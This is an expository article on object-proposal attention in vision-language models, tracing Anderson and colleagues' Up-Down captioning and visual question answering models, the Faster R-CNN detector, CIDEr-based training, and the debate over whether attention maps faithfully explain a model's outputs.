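# Object-proposal attention in vision-language models and its use as explanation

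## What attention maps show and what an explanation must do

Object-proposal attention is how some vision-language models select information from an image. A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text and produces text or an answer. An object detector first suggests boxes that probably contain objects, and the model then weighs these boxes by their relevance to the question it is answering or the next word it is writing. The method became standard after *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) used it in a system now called the Up-Down model.

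Each weight belongs to a region of the image, so anyone can draw the weights over the image as a heatmap, called an attention map. These maps are easy to make and pleasant to look at, and many researchers offer them as explanations of a model's output. Whether they explain it depends on what the weights are and what an explanation must do.

Two tasks recur in this literature. In image captioning, a model writes a sentence about a picture. *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) includes a photograph that the paper's model captioned "A woman is throwing a frisbee in a park." In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a question about an image. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (Kabir, Haque and colleagues, 2024) reproduces two photographs with the question "What color is the fire hydrant?" The right answer is "red" for one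 and "black" for the other. Dataset builders pair images like this because a model can otherwise do well by guessing from the wording of the question.

### Scores, weights and the weighted average

Earlier neural captioning systems squeezed the whole image into one vector, that is, one list of numbers. Attention keeps a separate vector for each part of the image and blends them afresh for every question or every word. Call the vectors $a_1, \dots, a_L$, and let $h$ be a vector that encodes the question or the caption so far. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, call $h$ the query, since it acts as a request for information. A small function $f$, which the model learns in training, gives each part a score:

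$$e_i = f(a_i, h)$$

The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{L} \exp(e_k)}$$

The model then passes on the weighted average of the vectors:

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \alpha_i a_i$$

Suppose an image has three parts with scores 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores.

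The attention weights sum to one even when the image is no help. According to Kabir and colleagues, "yes" was the answer to 55.86% of the yes/no questions in VQA-v1, the first large VQA dataset. A model that has learned to answer "yes" from the wording alone will still compute weights, and the map will usually still have a brightest spot. Xu and colleagues partly addressed this by having their model compute, at each word, another number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the whole average and can reduce the image's influence, but a map of the weights does not show that number.

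All of this describes soft attention. In hard attention, the model picks one location at random, using the weights as probabilities, and passes on only that location's vector. Soft attention is a smooth function, so it can be trained with ordinary gradient methods, but Xu and colleagues had to estimate the gradient for hard attention by sampling. The two versions' captions scored similarly on the MS COCO dataset. Hard attention scored 25.0 against 24.3 on BLEU-4, which counts word sequences shared with human captions, and slightly lower than soft attention on another metric, METEOR.

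The difference looks larger for explanation. If only the selected part of the input gets through, we know what information the rest of the model could use. For this reason, *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of explanations for text models, accepts hard selection as faithful by construction. The hard captioner of Xu and colleagues does not quite meet this condition. It writes the caption word by word with a recurrent network whose starting state comes from an average over all the image vectors, so the network receives some information from every location before it writes the first word.

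### From a grid to objects

The image vectors in *Show, Attend and Tell* are grid features. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, turns a crop of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of vectors, each with 512 numbers. To draw a map, Xu and colleagues enlarged the grid of weights sixteenfold in each direction and blurred it, which created the soft glow around objects. Each vector also depends on an area of the picture much larger than its own cell, and these areas overlap heavily, so the map is less exact about location than it looks.

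Xu and colleagues wrote that the maps "add an extra layer of interpretability" and matched human intuition well. They also used maps to suggest why the model produced some incorrect captions, such as "A man wearing a hat and a hat on a skateboard," but did not test whether the bright areas had caused the wrong words.

"Show, Attend and Tell" counted it as an advantage that its model needed no object detector, because the model could then give weight to things that are not objects. Anderson and colleagues took the opposite view. A grid divides every image the same way regardless of content, and any cell size trades coarse against fine detail. If a fire hydrant straddles four cells, information about it is spread over four vectors, each of which also describes pavement. If a detector puts one box around the hydrant, a single region feature can describe it, and the softmax can weigh that feature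 against those of the other boxes. Switching from grid cells to boxes changes the list of vectors but not the formulas.

Anderson and colleagues describe the detector as a kind of hard attention, since it keeps only a few of the many possible boxes. The model then assigns soft weights to those boxes. An object that the detector misses has no weight of its own, so a map of the weights cannot single it out, even if the right answer depends on it.

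The terms "bottom-up" and "top-down" come from the study of human vision. Top-down attention follows a person's current task, as when someone searches a desk for keys, while bottom-up attention is drawn by something striking, such as a sudden movement. Benoni and Ressler (2020), in *Dichotomy, Trichotomy, or a Spectrum*, note that most theories of visual attention have relied on this distinction for decades. *Top-down versus bottom-up control of attention* (2007) traces top-down signals to the frontal cortex and bottom-up signals to the sensory cortex.

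The distinction between bottom-up and top-down is less clear than the names suggest. In *What is Bottom-Up and What is Top-Down in Predictive Coding?*, Rauss and Pourtois (2013) complain that authors often use the terms but seldom define them. They describe an early experiment in which Kinchla and Wolfe showed people large letters made up of small ones. Whether people responded faster to the large letter or the small ones depended on the size of the display, and Kinchla and Wolfe concluded that perception runs "middle-out."

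The terms have narrower meanings in VLMs. Bottom-up attention selects regions from the image alone, and top-down attention weights those regions by the question or by the caption so far. This bottom-up attention only loosely resembles its counterpart in human vision. For example, a detector trained on labelled pictures of chairs will propose every chair in a lecture hall, though no single chair would catch a person's eye.

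### Transformers, heads and patch tokens

Later VLMs mostly use the transformer, a network design that relies on attention throughout instead of a recurrent network. A transformer works on a list of tokens, which are vectors that stand for words or pieces of words. In each layer, every token produces a "query" vector, which is compared with a "key" vector from each token it has access to. Softmax turns these comparisons into weights, and the token receives a weighted average of those tokens' "value" vectors. An attention head performs this computation with its own learned way of making queries, keys and values, and each layer runs several heads in parallel and combines their outputs. To feed in an image, designers return to a fixed grid, cutting the image into equal squares and converting each into a vector, called an image patch token, which the model can process together with the words.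 A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 sets of attention weights for each word it writes, so a single attention map shows either one of these sets or an average of many. Tokens also exchange information at every layer, so a bright patch on a map from a late layer shows a token's position, but the information in that token may have come from elsewhere.

### What people use a map to claim

An attention map can be used to support three different claims. The first is that certain parts of the image supplied most of what the next stage of the model received. The second is that the output would have been different without those parts. The third is that the answer is probably right because the model drew on sensible parts of the image.

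For a single layer of soft attention, the claim about reading is close to true by definition, because the weights are the coefficients of the average. It is not exact, because overlapping grid cells and mixed tokens cause the blurring already described.

An attention map does not establish what changed the answer. A weight sets how much of a region's vector enters the average, but does not determine how later layers use it. If two regions have nearly identical vectors, moving weight from one to the other changes the map but barely changes the average. Yet most of the debate is about claims of what changed the answer. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) observes that the main studies of attention as explanation share a narrow definition of explanation as identifying the inputs most important to a prediction. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019)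 reply to one of those studies that whether attention is explanation depends on how explanation is defined.

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, point out that people commonly assume that attention maps improve human trust and reliance. That assumption needs its own evidence, because trust involves a person as well as a model. A model may put nearly all its attention weight on the fire hydrant and still answer "red" when the hydrant is black. The map would then correctly show where the model attended and would, if anything, make the wrong answer more believable.

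### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the model's output, and plausible if it looks convincing to people, whether or not it is faithful. To show the danger of confusing the two, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

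They also warn against treating usefulness as proof of faithfulness. Imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept answers with highlighted content words and reject those with highlighted punctuation. Their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights accurately describes what the model did. People also can't judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. This rules out the most common way of vouching for an attention map, which is to look at it and find that it makes sense.

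An explanation simplifies, so it will always fail on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, instead of requiring it to be perfectly faithful.

### Deleting the evidence, and substituting the weights

A heatmap is meant to show which parts of an input are relevant to a model's output. Experimenters can check this with a deletion test, in which they hide the highlighted part, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. They then compare this with the change from hiding a random part of the same size. Without this comparison the result means little, because almost any damage to an input can disturb a model. A grey rectangle in a photograph, for example, may change the output simply because the training data contained no such rectangles.

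There are two ways to run the test, and they look for different things. Evidence is necessary if the answer fails without it, and sufficient if the answer survives on it alone. DeYoung and colleagues measure both. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its original answer on the input $x$, let $r$ be the highlighted part, and let $x \setminus r$ be the input without it:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

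$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

A large comprehensiveness score means that the answer depended on the highlighted part. For sufficiency, a small score is better, because it means that the highlighted part was nearly enough to produce the answer.

An image region can be necessary for an answer without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. If a photograph shows two dogs and the question is "How many dogs are there?", each dog is necessary and neither is sufficient. If it shows two people and the question is "Are there any people in the image?", either person is sufficient for "yes" and neither is necessary. Hiding one of them would not change the answer, so a deletion test could wrongly label that person irrelevant. Jacovi and Goldberg note that methods offering heatmaps as explanations assume each part of the input contributes independently of the others. The two people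 violate this assumption because hiding one matters only if the other is hidden too.

DeYoung and colleagues ran such a test on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset in which people had marked the sentences that support each answer. They scored the words of each text by attention weight, by two other methods and at random. Attention was the most plausible method, agreeing with the human markings at 0.244, against 0.208 for LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. On comprehensiveness, attention scored 0.036, against 0.029 for random scores and 0.213 for LIME, so it was close to useless for finding the words the answer depended on. These were text models, and the result does not automatically carry over to images.

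Another test changes the attention weights while keeping the input fixed. The experimenter shuffles the weights, or searches for a very different set, and checks whether the output changes. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) describe a hostile film review that a model scores at 0.01, near the negative end of its scale. The original map highlights the word "waste." With other weights, which highlight "was," the score is still 0.01. They argue that the two words cannot both be the one responsible, so neither map should count as the reason for the score.

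The substitution test changes the attention weights, while the deletion test changes the input. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, point out that in a recurrent network of this kind the vector at each position reflects the entire text, so a weight applies to a word in its context. The vector at "was" may contain much of the information from "waste," so deleting "waste" from the review could change the prediction even though moving the weight away from it did not.

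## The Up-Down captioning model

The Up-Down captioner consists of two networks, which Anderson and colleagues trained one after the other. An object detector turns a photograph into a list of vectors, one for each box it keeps. A recurrent network then writes the caption from that list, computing new weights over the boxes for each word. The detector has no access to the caption, so the attention maps for all the words in a caption use the same boxes.

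### How the detector picks its boxes

The detector, which Ren, He and colleagues introduced in *Faster R-CNN* (2015), has two stages. The proposal stage finds boxes that probably contain an object, and the classification stage identifies the objects. Both use the same feature map, a grid of vectors that a convolutional network computes from the whole image. For an image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, the grid has about 60 by 40 positions.

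At every position the detector starts from template boxes called anchors. In the default design of Ren and colleagues there are nine, with areas of 128², 256² or 512² pixels, and each size comes as a square, a wide rectangle and a tall one. That makes over 20,000 anchors for one image. A small network slides over the grid and computes an objectness score for each anchor, which estimates the probability that it contains an object and not just background. The same network computes four corrections that move and resize the anchor to fit the object. If an anchor has its centre at $x_a$ and a width of $w_a$, the corrections $t_x$ and $t_w$ give a box with centre $x$ and width $w$:

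$$x = x_a + w_a t_x, \qquad w = w_a e^{t_w}$$

For an anchor centred at pixel 200 and 128 pixels wide, a centre correction of 0.25 and a width correction of 0.5 give a box centred at pixel 232 and about 211 pixels wide. The vertical corrections work the same way.

Many of the resulting boxes cover the same object, so the detector removes most of the duplicates through non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest score, discards every box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Overlap is measured as intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one of them shifted 10 pixels to the side, share 9,000 of 11,000 pixels, an overlap of 0.82. With a shift of 20 pixels, the overlap is 0.67. The limit at this stage is 0.7, so the detector would discard one box in the first case and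 keep both in the second. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, about 2,000 proposals per image remained.

Ren and colleagues tested how much the objectness scores contribute by removing them from a trained system. The detector's mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, was 55.1% with the 100 highest-scoring proposals and 44.6% with 100 chosen at random. With 1,000 proposals, it was 56.3% with the scores and 55.8% without them, so the ranking matters most when few proposals are kept.

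In the classification stage, region pooling takes the part of the feature map under each proposal and resamples it to a fixed size, 14 by 14 in the Up-Down model. The last layers of the network, a 101-layer ResNet, then process the resampled map. Averaging their output over all positions gives the region feature, a vector of 2,048 numbers. A small box around a player's mouthguard and a large box around the night sky both produce vectors of this length.

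The detector uses these vectors to compute a probability for every object class and to adjust the boxes once more. It then runs non-maximum suppression again, this time separately for each class and with a stricter limit of 0.3. Anderson and colleagues keep a box if at least one class has a probability above 0.2, up to a maximum of 100 boxes. A cluttered kitchen therefore usually yields more vectors than an empty beach. They found that taking the top 36 boxes in every image worked almost as well.

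### Learning what counts as an object

Anderson and colleagues started with a ResNet that could already classify photographs from ImageNet, a large set of labelled images. They then trained the detector on a dataset of about 108,000 images that Krishna, Zhu and colleagues presented in *Visual Genome* (2016). Crowd workers had drawn boxes on these images and described the contents in their own words. Krishna and colleagues extracted objects and attributes from the descriptions, such as the object "fire hydrant" and the attribute "yellow" from "yellow fire hydrant." The average image has 42 descriptions and 21 objects.

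Anderson and colleagues took their classes from free text. They began with 2,000 object classes and 500 attribute classes, then removed by hand the abstract ones that the detector handled badly, which left 1,600 and 400. They did not merge overlapping classes such as "person," "man" and "guy," or "tree" and "trees." They also kept classes that are hard to box, such as "sky" and "grass," so the captioner can give weight to backgrounds as well as objects.

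The overlapping class names affect attention maps because they can leave several boxes around one person in the list. The final round of suppression works class by class, so the best box for "man" does not remove the best box for "guy," even when the two differ only slightly.

The detector also learned to predict attributes. An extra output layer takes the region feature and the object's correct class, and assigns a probability to each of the 400 attributes and to "no attribute". Since the layer is already given the class, it needs the region feature to determine details such as whether a hydrant is yellow or red. Training therefore favours region features that encode an object's colour and condition as well as its class.

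About 51,000 of the Visual Genome images also appear in MS COCO, the dataset that supplied the captions. Anderson and colleagues placed each of these images in the same split of both datasets, so the detector did not train on images from the captioning test set.

### What the captioner receives

Pictures of the detector's output show boxes labelled with an attribute followed by an object class. The captioner receives the region features but not these labels. For a box labelled "couch", it receives 2,048 numbers, and it has to learn from human captions which words go with which vectors. A picture that combines the detector's labels with the captioner's attention weights would therefore show words that the captioner never received.

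The labels still have an indirect influence, because the detector keeps a box only if the probability of some class exceeds 0.2. If an object belongs to none of the 1,600 classes, the detector may drop it before the captioner starts.

The captioner does not receive the boxes' coordinates, and shuffling the list of vectors would not change the caption. Any information about where things are must therefore come from the vectors. They can contain some of this information because each one depends on pixels outside its box. In the larger of the two networks that Ren and colleagues tested, even a 3-by-3 window on the feature map depends on an area of the image 228 pixels across.

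The region features stay fixed while the captioner is trained. Anderson's public code for the model, *Up-Down-Captioner*, provides these features for the MS COCO images as a ready-made file, so other researchers could work with object proposals without running a detector.

### Writing one word

The caption writer has two layers of LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network. An LSTM carries a memory from one step to the next, and learned gates control how much of it the network keeps, replaces and outputs. At step $t$, each layer computes an output $h_t$ from its current input $x_t$ and its previous output:

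$$h_t = \text{LSTM}(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

The lower layer, called the attention LSTM, prepares the weighting. Its input joins three vectors end to end (the superscripts 1 and 2 stand for the lower and upper layer):

$$x_t^1 = [\,h_{t-1}^2,\ \bar{v},\ W_e \Pi_t\,]$$

Here $h_{t-1}^2$ is the upper layer's output at the previous word, and $\bar{v} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i v_i$ is the unweighted average of all $k$ region features. The symbol $\Pi_t$ identifies the previous word, which the learned matrix $W_e$ converts into a vector of 1,000 numbers. These inputs give the attention LSTM a summary of the sentence so far and of the whole image before it weighs individual boxes.

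Its output $h_t^1$ plays the part of the query. Each region feature $v_i$ gets a score:

$$e_{i,t} = w_a^{\top} \tanh(W_{va} v_i + W_{ha} h_t^1)$$

The matrices $W_{va}$ and $W_{ha}$ convert the region feature and the query into vectors of 512 numbers, which the model adds. Tanh maps each number in the sum to between −1 and 1, and the learned vector $w_a$ combines the results into one score. All regions go through the same function, so at a given word two boxes get different scores only if their feature vectors differ. As in other soft attention, softmax turns the scores into attention weights $\alpha_{i,t}$, which the model uses to compute a weighted average $\hat{v}_t$ of the region features.

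The upper layer, called the language LSTM, takes this average together with the query as its input:

$$x_t^2 = [\,\hat{v}_t,\ h_t^1\,]$$

Its output $h_t^2$ determines a probability for each of the 10,010 words in the vocabulary, where $y_t$ is the word at step $t$ and $W_p$ and $b_p$ are learned:

$$p(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}) = \text{softmax}(W_p h_t^2 + b_p)$$

The model chooses words using beam search. At each step, it extends the five most probable partial captions by one word and keeps the five most probable results. Anderson and colleagues also forbid the same word twice in a row. The model selects the final caption by its overall probability, so the caption may contain a word that was not the most probable one at its step.

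A region can influence a word even when its weight for that word is almost zero, and a map of $\alpha$ does not show this influence. With 36 boxes, each region makes up a thirty-sixth of the average $\bar{v}$. The Up-Down model feeds this average into the attention LSTM at every word, whereas the captioner of Xu and colleagues used such an average only for its starting state. The attention LSTM's output then goes directly into the language LSTM. Both LSTMs also have memory, so a region that had a large weight at "man" can still affect "couch" a few words later.

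### Training on words, then on CIDEr

Anderson and colleagues first trained the captioner to predict captions that people had written. If $y^*_1, \dots, y^*_T$ are the words of a human caption, the cross-entropy loss is:

$$L_{XE} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t^* \mid y_{1:t-1}^*)$$

A correct word adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if the probability was 0.1. The loss has no term for the attention weights, and nobody marked which box belongs to which word, so training favours whatever weighting helps predict the words, whether or not it would make sense to a person.

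*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret et al., 2016) describes two problems with cross-entropy training. During training, the model predicts each word from the correct previous words, but in use it predicts from its own previous words, so its mistakes accumulate. The cross-entropy loss also doesn't measure the whole-sentence metrics that researchers use to judge captions.

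One of these metrics is CIDEr, which Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh defined in *CIDEr* (2014). It measures how closely a caption resembles the captions that several people wrote for the same image. It breaks each caption into sequences of one to four words, called n-grams. Let $h_k(s)$ be the number of times that n-gram $k$ occurs in caption $s$, $|I|$ the number of images in the dataset, and $d_k$ the number of images with at least one human caption that contains the n-gram. Its weight in the caption is:

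$$g_k(s) = \frac{h_k(s)}{\sum_l h_l(s)} \log \frac{|I|}{d_k}$$

If "a" occurs in the captions of every image, its weight is zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. If "frisbee" occurs in the captions of one image in a hundred, the logarithm is about 4.6. A caption therefore scores higher when it shares informative words with the human captions, while common words have little effect on the score.

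For each length $n$, the weights form a vector $g^n(s)$. CIDEr compares the vector of the model's caption $c$ with those of the $m$ human captions $s_1, \dots, s_m$ by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for captions with no weighted n-grams in common:

$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c) \cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c) \rVert \, \lVert g^n(s_j) \rVert}$$

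The final score is the average for the four lengths.

Vedantam and colleagues tested how often CIDEr matched people's judgments of which of two captions was more similar to human descriptions. With 48 human captions per image, it matched 84% of the time. When both captions came from machines, the relevant case for comparing captioners, it matched 72.2% of the time, still the highest rate among the metrics they tested.

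Vedantam and colleagues also warned that a system optimised for a metric can score well with sentences that people judge to be poor. For example, a system could raise its score on the original CIDEr by repeating words that were likely to be right. They therefore designed a variant, CIDEr-D, which penalises a caption for differing in length from the human ones and gives no credit for extra repetitions. The MS COCO evaluation server uses this variant. CIDEr-D also multiplies the score by 10, and papers usually multiply it by another 100, so a CIDEr of 113.5 is not a percentage.

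Rennie and colleagues proposed training on the metric directly. Their method has the model write one caption by drawing words at random from its own probabilities, and another by always taking the most probable word. Call the captions $y^s$ and $\hat{y}$, and let $r$ be the CIDEr score. Training then follows the approximate gradient

$$\nabla L_R \approx -\big(r(y^s) - r(\hat{y})\big)\, \nabla \log p(y^s)$$

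If the random caption scores 1.3 and the other caption scores 1.1, the difference is positive and the update makes the random caption more probable. If the random caption scores lower, the update makes it less probable. Rennie and colleagues used this method to raise the best CIDEr score on the MS COCO server from 104.9 to 114.7.

Anderson and colleagues used the same method in a second phase of training, but drew the random caption only from those that beam search had found, because these usually included at least one with a very high score. One pass through the training data was then enough, and it took less than an hour on two graphics processors. In this phase, too, the training objective depends only on the caption's words, not on where the attention weights were.

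### Turning weighted boxes into a heatmap

The captioner computes one weight per box, but a heatmap needs a value for every pixel. For a grid this is simple, because the cells do not overlap. Proposed boxes overlap a great deal. Jiang, Misra and colleagues (2020), in *In Defense of Grid Features for Visual Question Answering*, describe one way to draw them. They pass the weight of each box to all the pixels in it, average the values that each pixel receives, and rescale every map to run from 0 to 1. If $B(p)$ is the set of boxes that contain pixel $p$, its value before rescaling is:

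$$M(p) = \frac{1}{|B(p)|} \sum_{i \in B(p)} \alpha_i$$

Anderson and colleagues also draw the weights on individual pixels, and they outline the box with the highest weight in red.

Averaging the weights of overlapping boxes can make an object with less total weight look brighter on the map. Suppose there are five nearly identical boxes around a dog and one box around a separate frisbee. Each dog box has a weight of 0.1, the frisbee box has 0.2, and the remaining 0.3 is spread thinly over other boxes. The dog boxes together have half of the total weight, but the map has a value of 0.1 on the dog and 0.2 on the frisbee, and the red outline goes around the frisbee. If the weights were added instead, the dog would be brighter, at 0.5 against 0.2. Readers therefore need to know which rule was used to draw the map in order to interpret it.

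Rescaling hides how selective the model was. If 36 boxes have nearly equal weights of about 0.028, the model has hardly selected anything, but the brightest pixel still has a value of 1, just as it would if one box had 90% of the weight. A box also colours all its pixels evenly. Much of a rectangle around a man with outstretched arms is background, and the map cannot show whether the man or the background made the box's vector useful. A list of the boxes with their weights would avoid the problems of averaging and rescaling, but it is much harder to read than a picture.

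### The scores in 2017

Anderson and colleagues ran the same captioner on grid features to measure what the object proposals contributed. The grid features came from a ResNet trained only on ImageNet. They resized its output to 10 by 10 cells, giving 100 vectors, the same as the detector's maximum. The table gives the results on 5,000 test images from MS COCO. Xu and colleagues also used BLEU-4 and METEOR. SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations that captions mention.

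| Metric | Grid baseline, cross-entropy | Up-Down, cross-entropy | Grid baseline, CIDEr-optimised | Up-Down, CIDEr-optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 105.4 | 113.5 | 111.1 | 120.1 |
| BLEU-4 | 33.4 | 36.2 | 34.0 | 36.3 |
| METEOR | 26.1 | 27.0 | 26.5 | 27.7 |
| SPICE | 19.2 | 20.3 | 20.2 | 21.4 |

The Up-Down model outperformed the baseline on every metric, and its CIDEr score was about 8% higher under both kinds of training. The baseline was competitive with the best models of Rennie and colleagues, which scored 101.3 with cross-entropy training and 114.0 with CIDEr optimisation on the same images, each picked from four training runs. However, the Up-Down model had the Visual Genome training as well as the boxes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the boxes. Jiang and colleagues later found that grid features with such training did about equally well.

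The gains from CIDEr optimisation were uneven. Anderson and colleagues split the SPICE score by topic, and the Up-Down model's score for counting rose from 6.5 to 18.4 in the second phase of training. Its scores fell from 12.7 to 11.4 for colour and from 4.5 to 3.2 for size, the latter below the baseline's 4.3. A higher CIDEr score evidently did not mean a better description in every respect, much as Vedantam and colleagues had warned.

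In July 2017, Anderson and colleagues submitted a combination of four Up-Down models to the MS COCO test server. It scored 117.9 on CIDEr when the server compared its captions with five human captions per image, and 120.5 with forty. It ranked first on all the reported metrics. The best previously published system had scored 116 and 118, so the lead over that system was much smaller than the lead over the team's own baseline. Region features later dominated the leaderboards for vision and language tasks, as Jiang and colleagues recount.

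### The couch in the bathroom

Anderson and colleagues also claim to have improved "the interpretability of the resulting attention weights," and support this with examples. In a photograph of a night game, which the model captioned "Two men playing frisbee in a dark field," the weights for "playing" are highest on the frisbee and one player's mouthguard, and those for "dark" are highest on the night sky. A viewer can supply a reason for the mouthguard, since athletes wear them, but the map would look the same if the word had come from the frisbee alone.

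Their most striking example is a photograph of a bathroom that contains a couch and no toilet. The baseline generated the caption "A man sitting on a toilet in a bathroom," while the Up-Down model generated "A man sitting on a couch in a bathroom." Anderson and colleagues say the baseline presumably relied on patterns in language, since captions that mention a bathroom often mention a toilet too. They credit the Up-Down model with identifying the couch and producing "more interpretable attention weights."

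The Up-Down caption is clearly better, and it is encouraging that the model wrote an unexpected word that fits the image. But the example does not show that the attention weight on the couch produced the word. Information about the couch could also have reached the language LSTM through the average over all regions. The detector's training on Visual Genome could also explain the difference, since it may have produced vectors that make couches easier to recognise, with or without boxes. One chosen photograph also cannot establish how often either captioner invents objects.

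The baseline's caption also has an attention map, which outlines a region in red for the word "toilet", although the room has no toilet. People tend to treat an outline around the right object as the reason the model chose the right word, so they would have to treat this outline as the reason the baseline chose a wrong one.

Anderson and colleagues also include a failure. The model described a jumping dog as "laying in the grass with a frisbee," and they write that the boxes may have cut off the dog's head and feet. Using an attention map this way is useful because it suggests an explanation that someone could test by adding a box around the whole dog and rerunning the captioner, though the paper reports no such test.

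For a deletion test on the couch, an experimenter would have to cover the couch in the photograph and run the detector again, which could change the other boxes too. Removing only the couch's box from the list would leave overlapping boxes whose vectors may encode parts of the couch. With the couch covered, the word "couch" should become less probable, and by more than when a patch of the same size covers another part of the room.

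## The Up-Down question-answering model and the effect of a large weight

For visual question answering, Anderson and colleagues used the same region features as in the captioner but a simpler network. This model weighs the boxes once per question rather than once per word, so each answer comes with one attention map. It has no separate input for the average of all regions and no memory of earlier weightings, so all its information about the image passes through a single weighted average. If an attention map explains the output of any network, it should do so here, so this model is well suited to studying how a large weight affects an answer.

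### From a question to 3,129 scores

*Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (Teney, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) gives the full specification. The model splits the question into words and keeps the first 14. Only about 0.25% of questions are longer. It converts each word into a vector of 300 numbers, with starting values from GloVe, a public set of word vectors computed from a large body of text. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, processes these vectors in order. Its final state is a vector $q$ of 512 numbers that represents the question.

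Several later steps use a gated tanh layer. For an input $x$, it computes

$$\tilde{y} = \tanh(Wx + b), \qquad g = \sigma(W'x + b'), \qquad y = \tilde{y} \circ g$$

Here $W$, $W'$, $b$ and $b'$ are learned, the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\circ$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The vector $g$ acts as a gate that scales each element of $\tilde{y}$. If an element of $\tilde{y}$ is 0.8 and the matching element of $g$ is 0.1, the layer outputs 0.08. When Teney and colleagues replaced these layers with ReLU layers, a common type that sets negative numbers to zero, accuracy fell from 63.15% to 61.63%.

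To score a region, the model joins its feature vector $v_i$ and the question vector end to end and passes them through one such layer, $f_a$. A learned vector $w_a$ turns the result into a single number:

$$e_i = w_a^{\top} f_a([\,v_i, q\,])$$

Softmax converts the scores into attention weights $\alpha_i$, and the model computes the pooled image vector $\hat{v} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$. Each score depends only on the question and one region, so the other regions affect that region's weight only through the softmax.

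The model then combines the question with the image:

$$h = f_q(q) \circ f_v(\hat{v})$$

The functions $f_q$ and $f_v$ are gated tanh layers that each produce 512 numbers. The model multiplies their outputs element by element, so the question affects which image information counts. For instance, if one element of the image vector encodes colour, it could be multiplied by a number near 1 when the question is about colour and by a number near 0 when the question is about quantity.

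Another gated tanh layer, $f_o$, and a learned matrix $W_o$ turn $h$ into a score for each of 3,129 candidate answers:

$$p = \sigma(W_o f_o(h))$$

The candidates are the correct answers that occur more than eight times in the training data. The model picks the candidate with the highest score and cannot produce any other answer. About 7% of the training questions have no correct answer among the candidates.

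Because the last step uses a sigmoid instead of a softmax, the scores do not have to sum to one, and several answers can score highly together. This suits the data, in which ten people answered each question and often disagreed. Roughly speaking, an answer counts as fully correct if at least three of them gave it, and as one-third or two-thirds correct if one or two did. If $s_j$ is this target for answer $j$, the training loss for one question is

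$$L = -\sum_{j} \big[\, s_j \log p_j + (1 - s_j) \log(1 - p_j) \,\big]$$

As in the captioner, the loss has no term for the attention weights.

### VQA v2.0 and the 2017 challenge

Anderson and colleagues tested the model on VQA v2.0. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) introduced this dataset in *Making the V in VQA Matter* because models could answer too many questions in the original VQA dataset without using the image. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the original questions starting with "What sport is," and "2" to 39% of those starting with "How many." People had written the questions while looking at the pictures, so they rarely asked about things that were not there. Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" gave an accuracy of 87%.

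To make the image matter, Goyal and colleagues showed crowd workers a question, its answer and 24 pictures similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new picture. The resulting dataset has about 1.1 million question-image pairs, and most questions appear with two similar images that require different answers. A model that uses only the question must get the answer wrong for at least one of the two images.

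The balancing is incomplete. For 22% of the questions, workers could not find a suitable picture, such as one where the answer to "What color is the banana?" is not yellow. In about 9% of cases, the most common answer for the new picture was the same as for the old one. A model given only the questions still scored 44.26% on the test set, compared with 25.98% for always answering "yes."

The table compares the Up-Down model with the best grid baseline on the validation set. Accuracies are percentages.

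| Question type | Grid baseline | Up-Down | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 77.6 | 80.3 | 3% |
| Number | 37.7 | 42.8 | 14% |
| Other | 51.5 | 55.8 | 8% |
| All | 59.4 | 63.2 | 6% |

The baseline divided the image into 7 by 7 cells and used a network with about twice as many layers as the detector's. A finer 14 by 14 grid did worse, at 57.9%. Teney and colleagues suggest this is because the coarser cells were closer to the size of the objects. As with captioning, the detector's training on Visual Genome may account for some of the gain.

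Teney and colleagues also found that the model was right about both images in only 34.7% of pairs, against 29.5% for the grid baseline. They consider this measure more representative of progress on the task than the usual accuracy.

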